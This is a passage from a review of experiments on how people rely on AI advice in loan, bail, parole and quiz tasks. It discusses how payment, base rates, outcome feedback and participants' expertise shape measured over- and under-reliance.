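2. Set the base pay, taking into account the time, difficulty and skill involved, and test it in a pilot study.
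3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and, if so, how much, for what behavior, and how performance converts into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the payment may have influenced the results.

They also provide a template for reporting these decisions and a public collection of payment schemes from earlier studies.

One of their worked examples shows why the third step is difficult. In a trip-planning study, researchers had paid participants £8 an hour plus £0.20 for each right answer. Kaur and colleagues considered paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from copying it. They decided against this because the study was about how people rely on AI when nobody pays them to be skeptical. They only reasoned through the change and did not rerun the study with a different payment. Researchers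 could also use the third step to account for the different costs of a default and a refused loan.

### Heavier penalties for mistakes

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, tested whether people treat AI advice differently when the penalty for mistakes is larger. In a concurrent design, 404 people each judged 40 LendingClub loans. The AI gave a verdict and a confidence level for each loan, and the researchers told participants that the confidence levels were calibrated, so verdicts given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Everyone earned 10 points for a right answer. One group lost 5 points for a wrong answer, and the other lost 20.

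The penalty was the same for both kinds of mistake, so a participant who only wanted to earn as much as possible should have made the same choices in either group. Any difference between the groups must come from something else, such as greater caution.

Wang and colleagues looked for that difference by fitting mathematical models of how people choose. In the model they used to compare the groups, a person first combines the AI's confidence with their own opinion into a single belief, p, that the AI is right. The person then distorts this belief according to the formula

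distorted belief = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and uses the result to compare the likely earnings from accepting and rejecting the verdict. The person usually picks the better option, but is also drawn toward their own original answer. If k is 1, there is no distortion. A higher k makes beliefs more extreme, and a lower k pulls them toward 50%.

The best-fitting k was 1.99 with the small penalty and 0.63 with the large one. A person who was 70% sure that the AI was right would therefore act as if they were 84% sure in the first group and 63% sure in the second. Whether people agreed with the AI also influenced their choices more when the penalty was large. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher stakes make people believe the AI less and rely more on their own judgment.

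This conclusion depends heavily on the model. Participants never gave an answer before seeing the advice, so Wang and colleagues used a separate group of 211 people to estimate what an average person would have thought. Their best models also predicted choices no better than a standard logistic regression, so other explanations of the behavior remain possible.

Haduong and Smith (2024) changed the conclusion of *Raising the Stakes* after collecting more data. In their first version, 85 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the sampled reviews. One group expected a fixed payment. The other could lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on eight of the reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on the other eight. Compared with the fixed-payment group, people switched to right advice more often when they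 could lose 80 cents, but were worse at keeping right answers against wrong advice when they could lose 10 cents. In that version, they concluded that pressure improves the use of AI advice, even though overall accuracy was 49% with the penalties and 48% without.

In the 80-cent set, three mistakes were enough to lose the whole $2 bonus, and a person who is right about half the time will make about four mistakes in eight reviews. Many participants therefore had no bonus left to lose in the last few reviews, though they could not be sure of this because they received no feedback.

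The latest version, from 2025, has 302 participants and larger sums. People earned 50 cents for each right answer, and some also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Those who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the AI gave no explanation, the possible loss had little effect on whether people switched to right advice, and it made them worse at keeping their own right answers. Haduong and Smith now report no consistent benefit from this kind of pressure. A 30-second time limit was clearly harmful. People rushed, finishing in about 20 seconds on average, and relied heavily on the AI.

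### When checking the AI is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats reliance partly as a choice about effort. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer earns 10 cents, and 30 seconds of checking always reveals a mistake. Each check then earns an average of 2 cents, or $2.40 an hour. A participant who accepts the AI's answer unchecked may have decided that the work isn't worth the pay. If a right answer earned $1, checking would be worth $24 an hour.

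Their experiments, in which people solved mazes with AI help, support this account. Over-reliance fell when the bonus was larger. It rose when explanations were harder to understand, which makes checking more work. On difficult mazes, people who saw an explanation over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer, presumably because the explanation saved them more effort there. Vasconcelos et al. also found that people would give up some money for an AI's help with a harder task or for clearer explanations.

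Participants can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but they can't determine from a loan applicant's profile whether the applicant repaid. A larger bonus can make them read the profile more carefully, but this helps only if the profile contains a clue that the AI is wrong. The hotel reviews offered few such clues, since people were right only about half the time. This may be why higher pay led participants to spend more time on the task without becoming more accurate.

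### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Johnson (2025), in a different paper also called *Raising the Stakes*, changed the story and the payment together. Participants looked at X-rays of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, first alone and later with an AI that judged 28 of 40 images correctly. For one group, the disease was mild, and a £1.50 bonus began to shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. For the other, the disease was life-threatening, and a £4.50 bonus began to shrink below 90% and disappeared at 75%.

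The 28 people in the raised-stakes group took longer over their decisions than the 24 in the low-stakes group, but were no more accurate. They also made more mistakes on images that the AI had got wrong. Johnson had expected the opposite, and the result is more surprising because of how the bonuses worked. Copying the AI every time would give 70% accuracy, which earned no bonus in the raised-stakes group but about £1 in the low-stakes group, assuming that the bonus shrank evenly as accuracy fell.

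Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgment and deferred to the AI. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 3.09. Raising the stakes multiplied this ratio by 0.32, which brings it to about 1, so extra time stopped helping. The paper also reports that, with raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but its estimates do not clearly show this.

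The experiment is small, and the severity of the disease, the size of the bonus and the accuracy target all changed at once. The second group also may not have felt that more was at stake, since the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5 when Johnson asked how important the task was.

A much larger set of experiments found that money reduces reliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and they let participants answer "I don't know". In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, participants can expect to gain from answering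 only if they are more than 50% sure. The table gives the results of the third study, which had 843 participants. Those playing for money saw a reminder of the payment before every question.

| | "I don't know" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

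With money at stake, people asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 otherwise. They were right more often and said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. The reminder about the payment may have mattered, because money had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know" in the previous study, where the researchers explained the payment only once.

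The AI was nearly always wrong, so following it less was bound to improve people's answers. The experiment shows that 10 cents can make people more reluctant to use an AI, but not that it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong. With an accurate AI, the same reluctance could lower their scores. Participants in these studies could also decline, whereas in approve-or-reject tasks an unsure participant still has to choose.

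### Whether a small bonus makes a task high-stakes

Cau and Spano say that they turned their loan task "from low-stakes to high-stakes" by offering a bonus of £0.12 for each right decision. There were eight loans, so participants could earn at most £0.96 on top of £2.70 for about 18 minutes' work. Someone who copied the AI, which was right on five of the loans, would earn a bonus of £0.60, which is £0.36 less than someone who judged every loan correctly. Every participant was offered the same bonus rate, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus changed anyone's behavior.

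The case for offering some bonus comes from the definition of trust. Vereschak and colleagues argue that trust requires vulnerability, meaning that relying on someone could turn out badly. In their example, a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation of a harmless treatment for a minor illness shows confidence in the doctor, while a patient who accepts one that could have severe side effects shows trust. By this standard, a participant with nothing to lose cannot show trust in an AI, however often they follow it.

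This argument supports giving participants something to lose, but Vereschak and colleagues also warn that people may disregard a bonus that is too small. The sums in these experiments vary widely. The table shows how much better off a participant was after a right answer than after a wrong one.

| Experiment | Difference between a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Green and Chen | At most 5 cents |
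| Wang and colleagues | 3.75 cents with the small penalty, 7.5 cents with the large one |
| Cau and Spano | 12 pence |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 20 cents |
| Johnson | About 25 pence with low stakes and 75 pence with raised stakes, while the bonus was shrinking |
| Haduong and Smith (latest version) | 50 cents without the penalty, $1.30 with it |

"High-stakes" has no fixed meaning across these papers, so readers need to know the amounts. Wang and colleagues' "high" penalty put less money on each answer than almost any other experiment in the table, and Haduong and Smith's lower-pressure condition put more on each answer than Cau and Spano's supposedly high-stakes task. But the amounts alone do not predict the results. Small sums changed behavior in the film experiments, while much larger sums had little effect on accuracy with hotel reviews.

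A fictional scenario with serious consequences does not reliably replace money. Vereschak and colleagues describe a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility, and recommend that researchers who rely on virtual stakes check whether participants are absorbed enough to behave realistically.

Their objection applies to claims about trust more than to claims about reliance. Even when nothing is at stake, researchers can record whether people follow advice. Explaining the behavior is harder, because a participant who accepts the AI's verdict may trust it or may just want to finish quickly.

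Even a large bonus for participants would not reproduce the consequences of a real decision for the applicant. Researchers could add modest real consequences for others by letting participants' decisions determine donations to people in need. They could then test whether participants rely on AI differently when their mistakes hurt someone else, which they cannot test by changing only the participants' bonus.

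## Base rates and feedback

The payment rule sets the level of risk above which a participant should reject an applicant. To judge whether an applicant exceeds that level, the participant also needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have a bad outcome. Participants have to guess the base rate unless researchers state it or let them learn it through outcome feedback.

### The same AI at three default rates

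Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 70% of the applicants who would default and approving 70% of those who would repay. If half of 1,000 applicants would default, it recommends rejecting 350 defaulters and 150 good payers, so 70% of its reject recommendations are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 would default, it recommends rejecting 70 defaulters and 270 good payers, so only about 21% of its reject recommendations are right.

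| Default rate | Right reject recommendations | Right approve recommendations | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 210 of 420 (50%) | 490 of 580 (84%) | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 70 of 340 (21%) | 630 of 660 (95%) | 70% | 90% |

In general, if b is the default rate, c is the share of defaulters that the AI catches and g is the share of good payers that it clears,

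share of reject recommendations that are right = c × b ÷ [c × b + (1 − g) × (1 − b)]

At a default rate of 10%, applicants whom the AI would reject still have a 79% chance of repaying, so a participant who earns a flat bonus for right answers should ignore every recommendation to reject. The lender from the earlier example, who needs a repayment chance above 80%, should refuse these applicants, since 79% falls just short. At a default rate of 50%, even the applicants whom the AI would approve have only a 70% chance of repaying, so the lender should refuse everyone.

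The table assumes that the AI catches the same share of defaulters and clears the same share of applicants who would repay at every default rate. A developer who knew that few applicants default would normally adjust the model to reject fewer people. But the assumption can roughly hold in an experiment when researchers train a model on one mix of cases and show participants another.

### Balanced samples

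Researchers have a practical reason to include equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. If 10% of loans default, a random set of ten has a 35% chance of containing no defaults, in which case researchers can't test whether participants would spot one.

Balancing the cases makes the AI's reject recommendations more reliable than they would be at a bank. If the real default rate is 30% and half of these recommendations are right at that rate, 70% will be right in a balanced sample. Following all of them is therefore more sensible for a participant than for a loan officer. Accurate knowledge of lending may also hurt participants. Someone who knows that most borrowers repay will tend to approve more than half of the applicants, and some of those approvals will count as under-reliance in a balanced sample.

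The sample's default rate affects measured over-reliance even if people behave the same way. Suppose participants follow 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations to approve and 40% of its wrong recommendations to reject. In a balanced sample, the AI in the table makes both mistakes equally often, so over-reliance is 60%. At a default rate of 10%, 90% of its mistakes are wrong rejections, so over-reliance is 44%.

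The same problem arises when researchers add AI errors to a sample. They have to decide which kind to add, and adding equal numbers of both may create a mix that the model would never produce on ordinary applicants.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole experiment that varied the candidate's sex, ethnicity and status as a recidivist, along with the AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole. Each had two possible values, which gives 16 combinations, and participants made 16 decisions. If each combination appeared once, half of the candidates were recidivists, and the AI recommended parole for as many recidivists as non-recidivists. This makes it easy to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the candidate's ethnicity, but it also means that following the recommendation could not help participants identify recidivists.

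Green and Chen kept their base rates close to the natural rates. In their 2019 sample, 32.3% of defendants missed trial or were rearrested, compared with 29.8% of all released defendants in their data. The default rate among borrowers was 26% in both the sample and the full set. Because of selective labels, the rates among all defendants and applicants may be higher.

### The same defendants with a rarer outcome

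Lin and colleagues tested whether Dressel and Farid's finding that crowd workers were about as accurate as COMPAS would hold if the base rate, the feedback or the amount of information changed. They recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk, who each judged 50 profiles. No participants received AI advice, so the experiment compares people with algorithms and does not measure reliance.

| Source of profiles | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Number of cases |
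|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | Any rearrest | 48% | 1,000 |
| The same COMPAS records | Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 1,000 |
| LSI-R records, a midwestern state | Any rearrest | 29% | 311 |
| LSI-R records, a southwestern state | Return to prison or jail | 9% | 1,954 |

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) is a risk score covering ten areas of a person's life, such as criminal history, work and drug use. For the LSI-R cases, the researchers randomly gave participants either short profiles, with little beyond age, sex and past arrests, or enriched profiles, with a sentence on each of the ten areas. In all four experiments, they also randomly chose which participants would learn the outcome after each answer.

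Participants first picked one of six ranges of risk and then a more exact figure. They could not answer 50%, so the researchers could convert every estimate into a yes or a no. Participants earned $1 plus up to $5 under the squared-error rule that Green and Chen also used. The researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

| Outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' own model |
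|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent rearrest (11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Participants judged defendants from the same set of 1,000 in both rows. When the question changed from any crime to violent crime, both algorithms became much more accurate because the right answer was nearly always no, but people without feedback did not. They gave about 40 wrong answers in every 100. Only 11 defendants in 100 were arrested for a violent crime, so at most 11 of those errors were missed arrests and at least 29 were false alarms. Participants could have been right 89% of the time by using the stated base rate and always answering no.

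Asking about violent crime may have changed more than the base rate. For example, people may overestimate the risk of violence because it frightens them. The LSI-R results make fear less likely to be the whole explanation, because participants also overestimated the risk of any rearrest in one state and of reincarceration in the other, and did worse than the algorithms in both. But the LSI-R records describe different people in different places, so none of the comparisons changes only the base rate.

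Feedback made people less likely to predict reoffending as the session went on. The figures for people with feedback come only from their last ten answers, when each had seen at least 40 outcomes. Someone judging ten loan applicants would have far less opportunity to learn. Their 83% accuracy is still worse than answering no every time, so participants may have learned that violent rearrest is rare without getting any better at recognizing who was at risk.

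With the 48% base rate, feedback made a difference of only two percentage points. This suggests that the tie Dressel and Farid found was due more to the nearly even split between outcomes than to the feedback. The split was nearly even partly because of a case-selection mistake by ProPublica that Barenstein later corrected.

### Ranking people by risk

When an outcome is rare, people can score high accuracy mostly by predicting that it won't happen. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked whether people who reoffended had received higher estimates than people who did not. They used only participants who received no feedback, because the others were revising their idea of the base rate during the session. A participant who received feedback may give one defendant a 40% chance of reoffending early on and another 20% near the end without considering the second less dangerous.

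With short profiles, people ranked defendants about as well as a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, did with the same facts. With enriched profiles, the regression improved but people hardly did. Lin and colleagues had expected the additional facts to distract people, but people just made little use of them.

To show what this would mean in practice, Lin and colleagues imagined an agency that can supervise only some of the people in its caseload. If it supervised a random half, it would cover about half of those who go on to reoffend. The table shows the results of using enriched profiles to choose the riskiest half.

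| Who ranks people by risk | Share of reoffenders covered, 9% base rate | Share of reoffenders covered, 29% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Researchers' own model | 80% | 66% |

The model's improvement did not show up in its yes-or-no accuracy because very few people in the LSI-R records had an estimated risk above 50%. The best answer was no for almost everyone, with or without the additional facts.

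All the additional facts were relevant to risk, since they came from a tool built to predict it. A real case file also contains irrelevant and contradictory material. Lin and colleagues call for experiments that include such material, and those experiments might show a wider gap between people and models.

### Whether feedback can stand in for experience

Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid objects that Lin and colleagues took the feedback "a little too literally". Judges, parole boards and probation officers gather information about people over many years, and Dressel notes that crowd workers may have no experience of criminal justice. On this view, seeing a few dozen outcomes gives a beginner some of the knowledge a professional already has.

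Lin and colleagues reply in their paper that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released. The article also quotes the psychologist John Monahan, who has worked with one of Lin's co-authors. Monahan doubts that judges could match an algorithm when they face many possible risk factors and get no feedback.

Experience can correct a mistaken base rate only if people learn the outcomes. A judge who has handled thousands of bail hearings may hear about released defendants again mainly when police rearrest them, which could make reoffending seem more common than it is. A probation officer who meets the same people every month sees successes as well as failures. Farid's argument is therefore more convincing for probation officers than for judges, but it does not establish how well either group performs.

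Dressel also argues in Scientific American that 65% to 70% accuracy is too low for tools that can help keep someone in jail. The concern is reasonable, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether a tool is good enough for that use. COMPAS was 89% accurate on violent crime, which was no better than predicting that no one would commit any.

### When feedback made estimates worse

Participants in Green and Chen's Feedback condition, who learned the outcome after each estimate, did worse than people who saw the same risk scores without outcomes. With defendants, their average score was 0.751, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the risk scores without outcomes and 0.750 for people who saw only the profile, so feedback removed almost all the benefit of the advice. With loans, the corresponding averages were 0.779, 0.802 and 0.757, so feedback removed about half the benefit.

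The share of participants who gave exactly the AI's estimate dropped immediately, from 42.9% on the first defendant to an average of 26.4% over the next 39, where it never rose above 31.4%. Many participants moved to the ends of the scale. After the first case, answers of 0% became about 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans.

Green and Chen's explanation is that outcomes are all or nothing. Any single outcome will therefore make an estimate of 30% look somewhat wrong. A person who estimates a 30% risk of default and then learns that the borrower repaid may conclude that the right answer was 0%. But 30% may have been an excellent estimate, since about seven in ten borrowers with that risk repay.

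Lin and colleagues found that feedback helped, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Green and Chen's result, because the two experiments scored answers differently and their participants' estimates started at different levels. For their main results, Lin and colleagues counted how often an estimate fell on the right side of 50%. Green and Chen used the squared-error score, which also penalizes estimates for being too extreme. The table gives two invented examples of participants who respond to feedback by moving their estimates toward zero.

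| True risk | Estimate before feedback | Estimate after feedback | Yes-or-no accuracy | Average squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 60% | 2% | Rises from 11% to 89% | Rises from 0.66 to 0.89 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | Stays at 70% | Falls from 0.79 to 0.70 |

A participant who has no AI advice and greatly overestimates a rare outcome, as many of Lin and colleagues' participants did, will improve with almost any downward adjustment. A participant who starts by copying a good risk score on the screen has little to gain from feedback and could get worse. The habit of treating outcomes as the right answer can therefore help the first participant and hurt the second.

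This account is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. Lin and colleagues gave nobody a risk score, and Green and Chen had no group that received feedback without a risk score. Green and Chen also averaged all 40 answers, while Lin and colleagues used only the last ten from people who received feedback. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare four groups, given risk scores, feedback on outcomes, both, or neither. They would also have to mark the same people's answers both ways, once using all of them and once using only the last ten.

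Feedback also made racial differences larger in Green and Chen's experiment. On average, participants who received feedback went 1.3 percentage points above the risk score for Black defendants and 2.8 points below it for white defendants. This gap was 4.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for participants who saw only the score. The reason is unclear, but people who depart further from the score have more room to apply their own assumptions about race.

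### Learning how good the AI is

Feedback on outcomes also shows participants how often the AI is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much difference this makes. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, rather than judging profiles of people. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI before answering again. In the first two experiments, the AI was GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that is no longer available. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer, even when that answer was wrong.

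In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

| AI's record in the first four discussions | Students who had learned the right answers | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
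| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, so the groups might have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not and found the same pattern. This time, the last discussion was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

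Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct, which is much closer to the verdict in a loan task. Without feedback, 19% followed the final wrong message after four correct ones, and 16% did so after four wrong ones. With feedback, 25% and 6% did. The conversations were more persuasive. Among students who had conversations and received feedback, 67% gave up a right answer when the AI had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong.

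The students behind the 67% figure had correctly learned that the AI was usually right, and this led them to follow it when it was wrong. On average, they had been 95% sure of their own answers. Feedback helps people decide how much to rely on an AI overall, but it may not help them recognize when to reject its advice.

Feedback is also much less informative about an ordinary AI than about one that is always right or always wrong. In a typical loan task, participants judge ten applicants with an AI that is right about 70% of the time. An AI that guessed at random would get at least seven of the ten right about 17% of the time, so participants who see all ten outcomes still can't be very sure that the AI is better than guessing.

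Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people who receive no feedback judge the AI by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. In the study's sequential task, participants used facts about two people at a speed dating event to predict whether one wanted to see the other again.

Lu and Yin varied how often the AI agreed with people while keeping its accuracy at 70%. From a pilot study, they picked 20 cases on which at least 80% of people confidently gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. The AI agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Each time they made the AI disagree with a correct majority answer, they also made it disagree with an incorrect one, so that its accuracy stayed the same. All groups then got identical advice on ten more cases, about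 which people felt unsure.

Among 301 participants, those whose AI had agreed with them most were more likely to follow it on the last ten cases, whether its advice was right or wrong. They also considered it more accurate and competent, although it had been right exactly as often as the other participants' AIs.

Whether agreement is a good sign depends on the participant. If h is the participant's accuracy, a is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

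share of cases on which they agree = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

A participant who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate AI on 56%, so agreement is a useful clue to the AI's accuracy. But the unaided participants in He, Buijsman and Gadiraju's 2023 loan task were right only 43% of the time. They would agree with the 90% accurate AI on 44% of cases and with the 60% accurate one on 49%, so the less accurate AI would look slightly better to them.

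Misjudging the base rate causes the same problem. In Lin and colleagues' study, participants who received no feedback greatly overestimated how many defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime. An AI that predicted no violent rearrests at all would be right 89% of the time, but its predictions would differ from theirs for at least 29 of every 100 defendants. People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them could easily dismiss it as too lenient.

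In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% relied on it more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. The overall figure therefore replaced participants' own impression of the AI, but it was not necessarily a good guide to later cases, because both groups received the same advice on the last ten. He, Bharos and Gadiraju make the more general point in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that an AI's performance on one set of data can be misleading when later cases come from a different one.

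### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Workers in Dressel and Farid's study learned the correct answer within seconds. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and by then the loan officer is unlikely to remember what the AI recommended. A borrower may also default for a reason that neither the officer nor the AI could have predicted, such as an illness.

Selective labels also limit what people can learn from their own decisions, because a lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants. If a lender follows the earlier AI's advice on 1,000 applicants, 30% of whom would default, the lender approves 580, and 90 of those default. The advice was right for 84% of the approved applicants, and the only mistakes the lender can see are loans the AI should have rejected. The lender never learns that the AI also wrongly rejected 210 applicants who would have repaid.

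| | Someone who sees every outcome | Lender who follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent accuracy of the AI | 70% | 84% |
| Visible wrong approvals | 90 | 90 |
| Visible wrong rejections | 210 | 0 |
| Apparent default rate | 30% | 16% |

The two kinds of feedback could push people in opposite directions. Someone who sees every outcome will notice that the AI is too harsh and may start to overrule its rejections. The lender sees only that the AI is sometimes too lenient and may start to overrule its approvals. If this makes the lender too cautious, the extra refusals produce no outcomes that could reveal the mistake. The lender can learn whether the AI's rejections are right only by approving some of the applicants it rejects, ideally a random selection, because hand-picked ones may be better risks than the rest.

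Green and Chen, like Lin and colleagues, showed participants the outcome of every case, even for people the participant considered very risky. A loan task could easily give one-sided feedback instead, showing the outcome after an approval but not after a rejection. Comparing this with full feedback and no feedback would show whether people account for the missing outcomes or treat the AI as better than it is.

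Delayed feedback could have some advantages if it came as a summary of many cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and later tell them how many of the people they considered high-risk had reoffended. This might avoid the problem that Green and Chen found, because a judge who learns that 6 of 20 people rated at 30% reoffended has no reason to start answering 0% or 100%. It could also correct a general tendency to overestimate risk, but Lin and colleagues expect that improving judges' ability to rank people by risk would be harder. The summary would still leave out jailed defendants, because they have no outcome to report.

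### Mistakes near the start

A participant's first few cases may shape how they treat the AI for the rest of the session. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had feedback became less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. With the AI that was right half the time, 77% switched to its answer in the first discussion and 54% in the fourth. With the AI that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%.

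Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see mistakes, but their results suggest that people can also gain trust. Switching rose from 80% to 95% with the AI that was always right. In the third experiment, where students were very sure of their answers, 67% followed the AI after feedback had shown it to be right every time, compared with 38% without feedback. Students who already follow most advice may have little room to rely on it more, while those who are sure of their answers may need evidence that the AI is accurate before they follow it.

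Researchers sometimes try to keep participants from reacting strongly to a single AI mistake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers categorized images with the help of an AI. The researchers warned them that it might do well on images that people find difficult but sometimes miss ones that look easy. They added the warning because earlier studies had found that people can overreact to one poor recommendation from an algorithm. Participants who read such a warning may well keep using an AI that others would give up on, which makes it harder to compare reliance between experiments with and without a warning.

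Adding AI errors to a sample makes an early mistake more likely. Cau and Spano's model was normally right about 83% of the time, which would give a 31% chance of at least one mistake in its first two verdicts. It was wrong on three of the eight loans in their sample, so if the loans appear in random order, that chance rises to 64%.

Without feedback, participants can notice only that they disagree with the AI, so an early mistake matters only if it causes a disagreement. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, disagreements on cases about which participants felt sure reduced their reliance, but only if they had also felt sure on most of the cases where they agreed with the AI. This detail is less certain than the main result because the analysis left out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. It implies that correct advice can reduce trust as much as a real error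 if it looks wrong to the participant, and that an error may not reduce trust at all if the participant makes the same one.

These experiments varied how often the AI was wrong or disagreed with people, but not when its mistakes occurred. To test timing, researchers could show everyone the same loans and the same wrong verdicts, but put the mistakes at the start for half the participants and near the end for the others. A final set of loans, the same for everyone, would show whether early mistakes do more damage than late ones. Until researchers have checked this for a given task, randomizing the order of cases for each participant at least prevents one unlucky sequence from affecting the whole group.

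## Whether results hold with professionals and on other tasks

Judges, loan officers and other professionals make the decisions that approve-or-reject tasks imitate, but they rarely take part in the experiments. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Researchers can partly test whether the findings apply to other people, tasks and real decisions without running studies in courts or banks. They can give professionals a similar task or give lay people a different one.

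### Loan specialists with exact and simplified scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave a loan task to 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. They read shortened versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. Each application listed the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. After ten practice applications, each person judged 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. On top of base pay of $16 to $40, they earned 10 cents each time they approved an applicant who repaid on time or rejected one who did not.

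In one condition the specialists had no AI advice, and in another they saw the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment. In the other three conditions, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cutoff. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this simplification "coarsening".

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 68% |
| Exact estimate | 70% |
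| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, so the specialists' own judgment added very little. The exact estimate did not significantly improve on their unaided judgment. The 50% cutoff beat every other condition, although it gives less information than the exact estimate.

To see how less information can help, suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. With a flat bonus, approving is the better choice. A specialist who dislikes the application and gives that impression too much weight might settle on 45% and reject. If the specialist sees only "above 50%", this applicant looks the same as others with estimates of 80% or 95%, so the message is stronger evidence than a score of 60% and may change the specialist's mind. But the specialist sees the same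 message for an applicant at 95%, who loses some of the benefit of a very good score. Whether the gains exceed the losses depends on how many applicants are near the cutoff and how people use the scores, which is why Dreyfuss and Hoong needed an experiment.

The best cutoff also depends on the payoffs. The 50% cutoff suits this experiment's flat bonus, but the lender in the earlier example would need a cutoff of 80%, their decision threshold.

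As is common in studies of crowd workers, participants did better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone, which was right 82% of the time. A dozen years in lending evidently does not prevent people from doing worse than the AI. But the experiment had no lay group, so it cannot show how much difference experience makes.

Among the specialists, those with less experience were less accurate without advice and improved more with it, so experiments with crowd workers may overstate how much professionals would gain. The men gained almost four times as much from the AI as the women, although the two groups did about equally well without it. A sample's makeup can therefore affect the results for reasons other than expertise.

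The specialists who thought they had insight that the AI lacked also responded less to its advice. They had no such advantage in this task, because the AI had received everything in the application. But at work, a loan officer may well know something that the software does not, so a habit of overruling the software could be sensible there and still count as under-reliance in the experiment.

### Judges, and the difference between risk and punishment

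In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges written sentencing cases with or without a risk score. The score made judges more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent one.

This is relevant to Green and Chen's finding that a risk score can change how crowd workers act on risk and widen a racial gap in detention. The two studies involve different kinds of decisions and disparities, so one does not replicate the other. But both show that a score's effect can depend on who the defendant is, and the second shows this with judges who pass sentence. The judges were still deciding on paper, and their decisions did not send anyone to prison.

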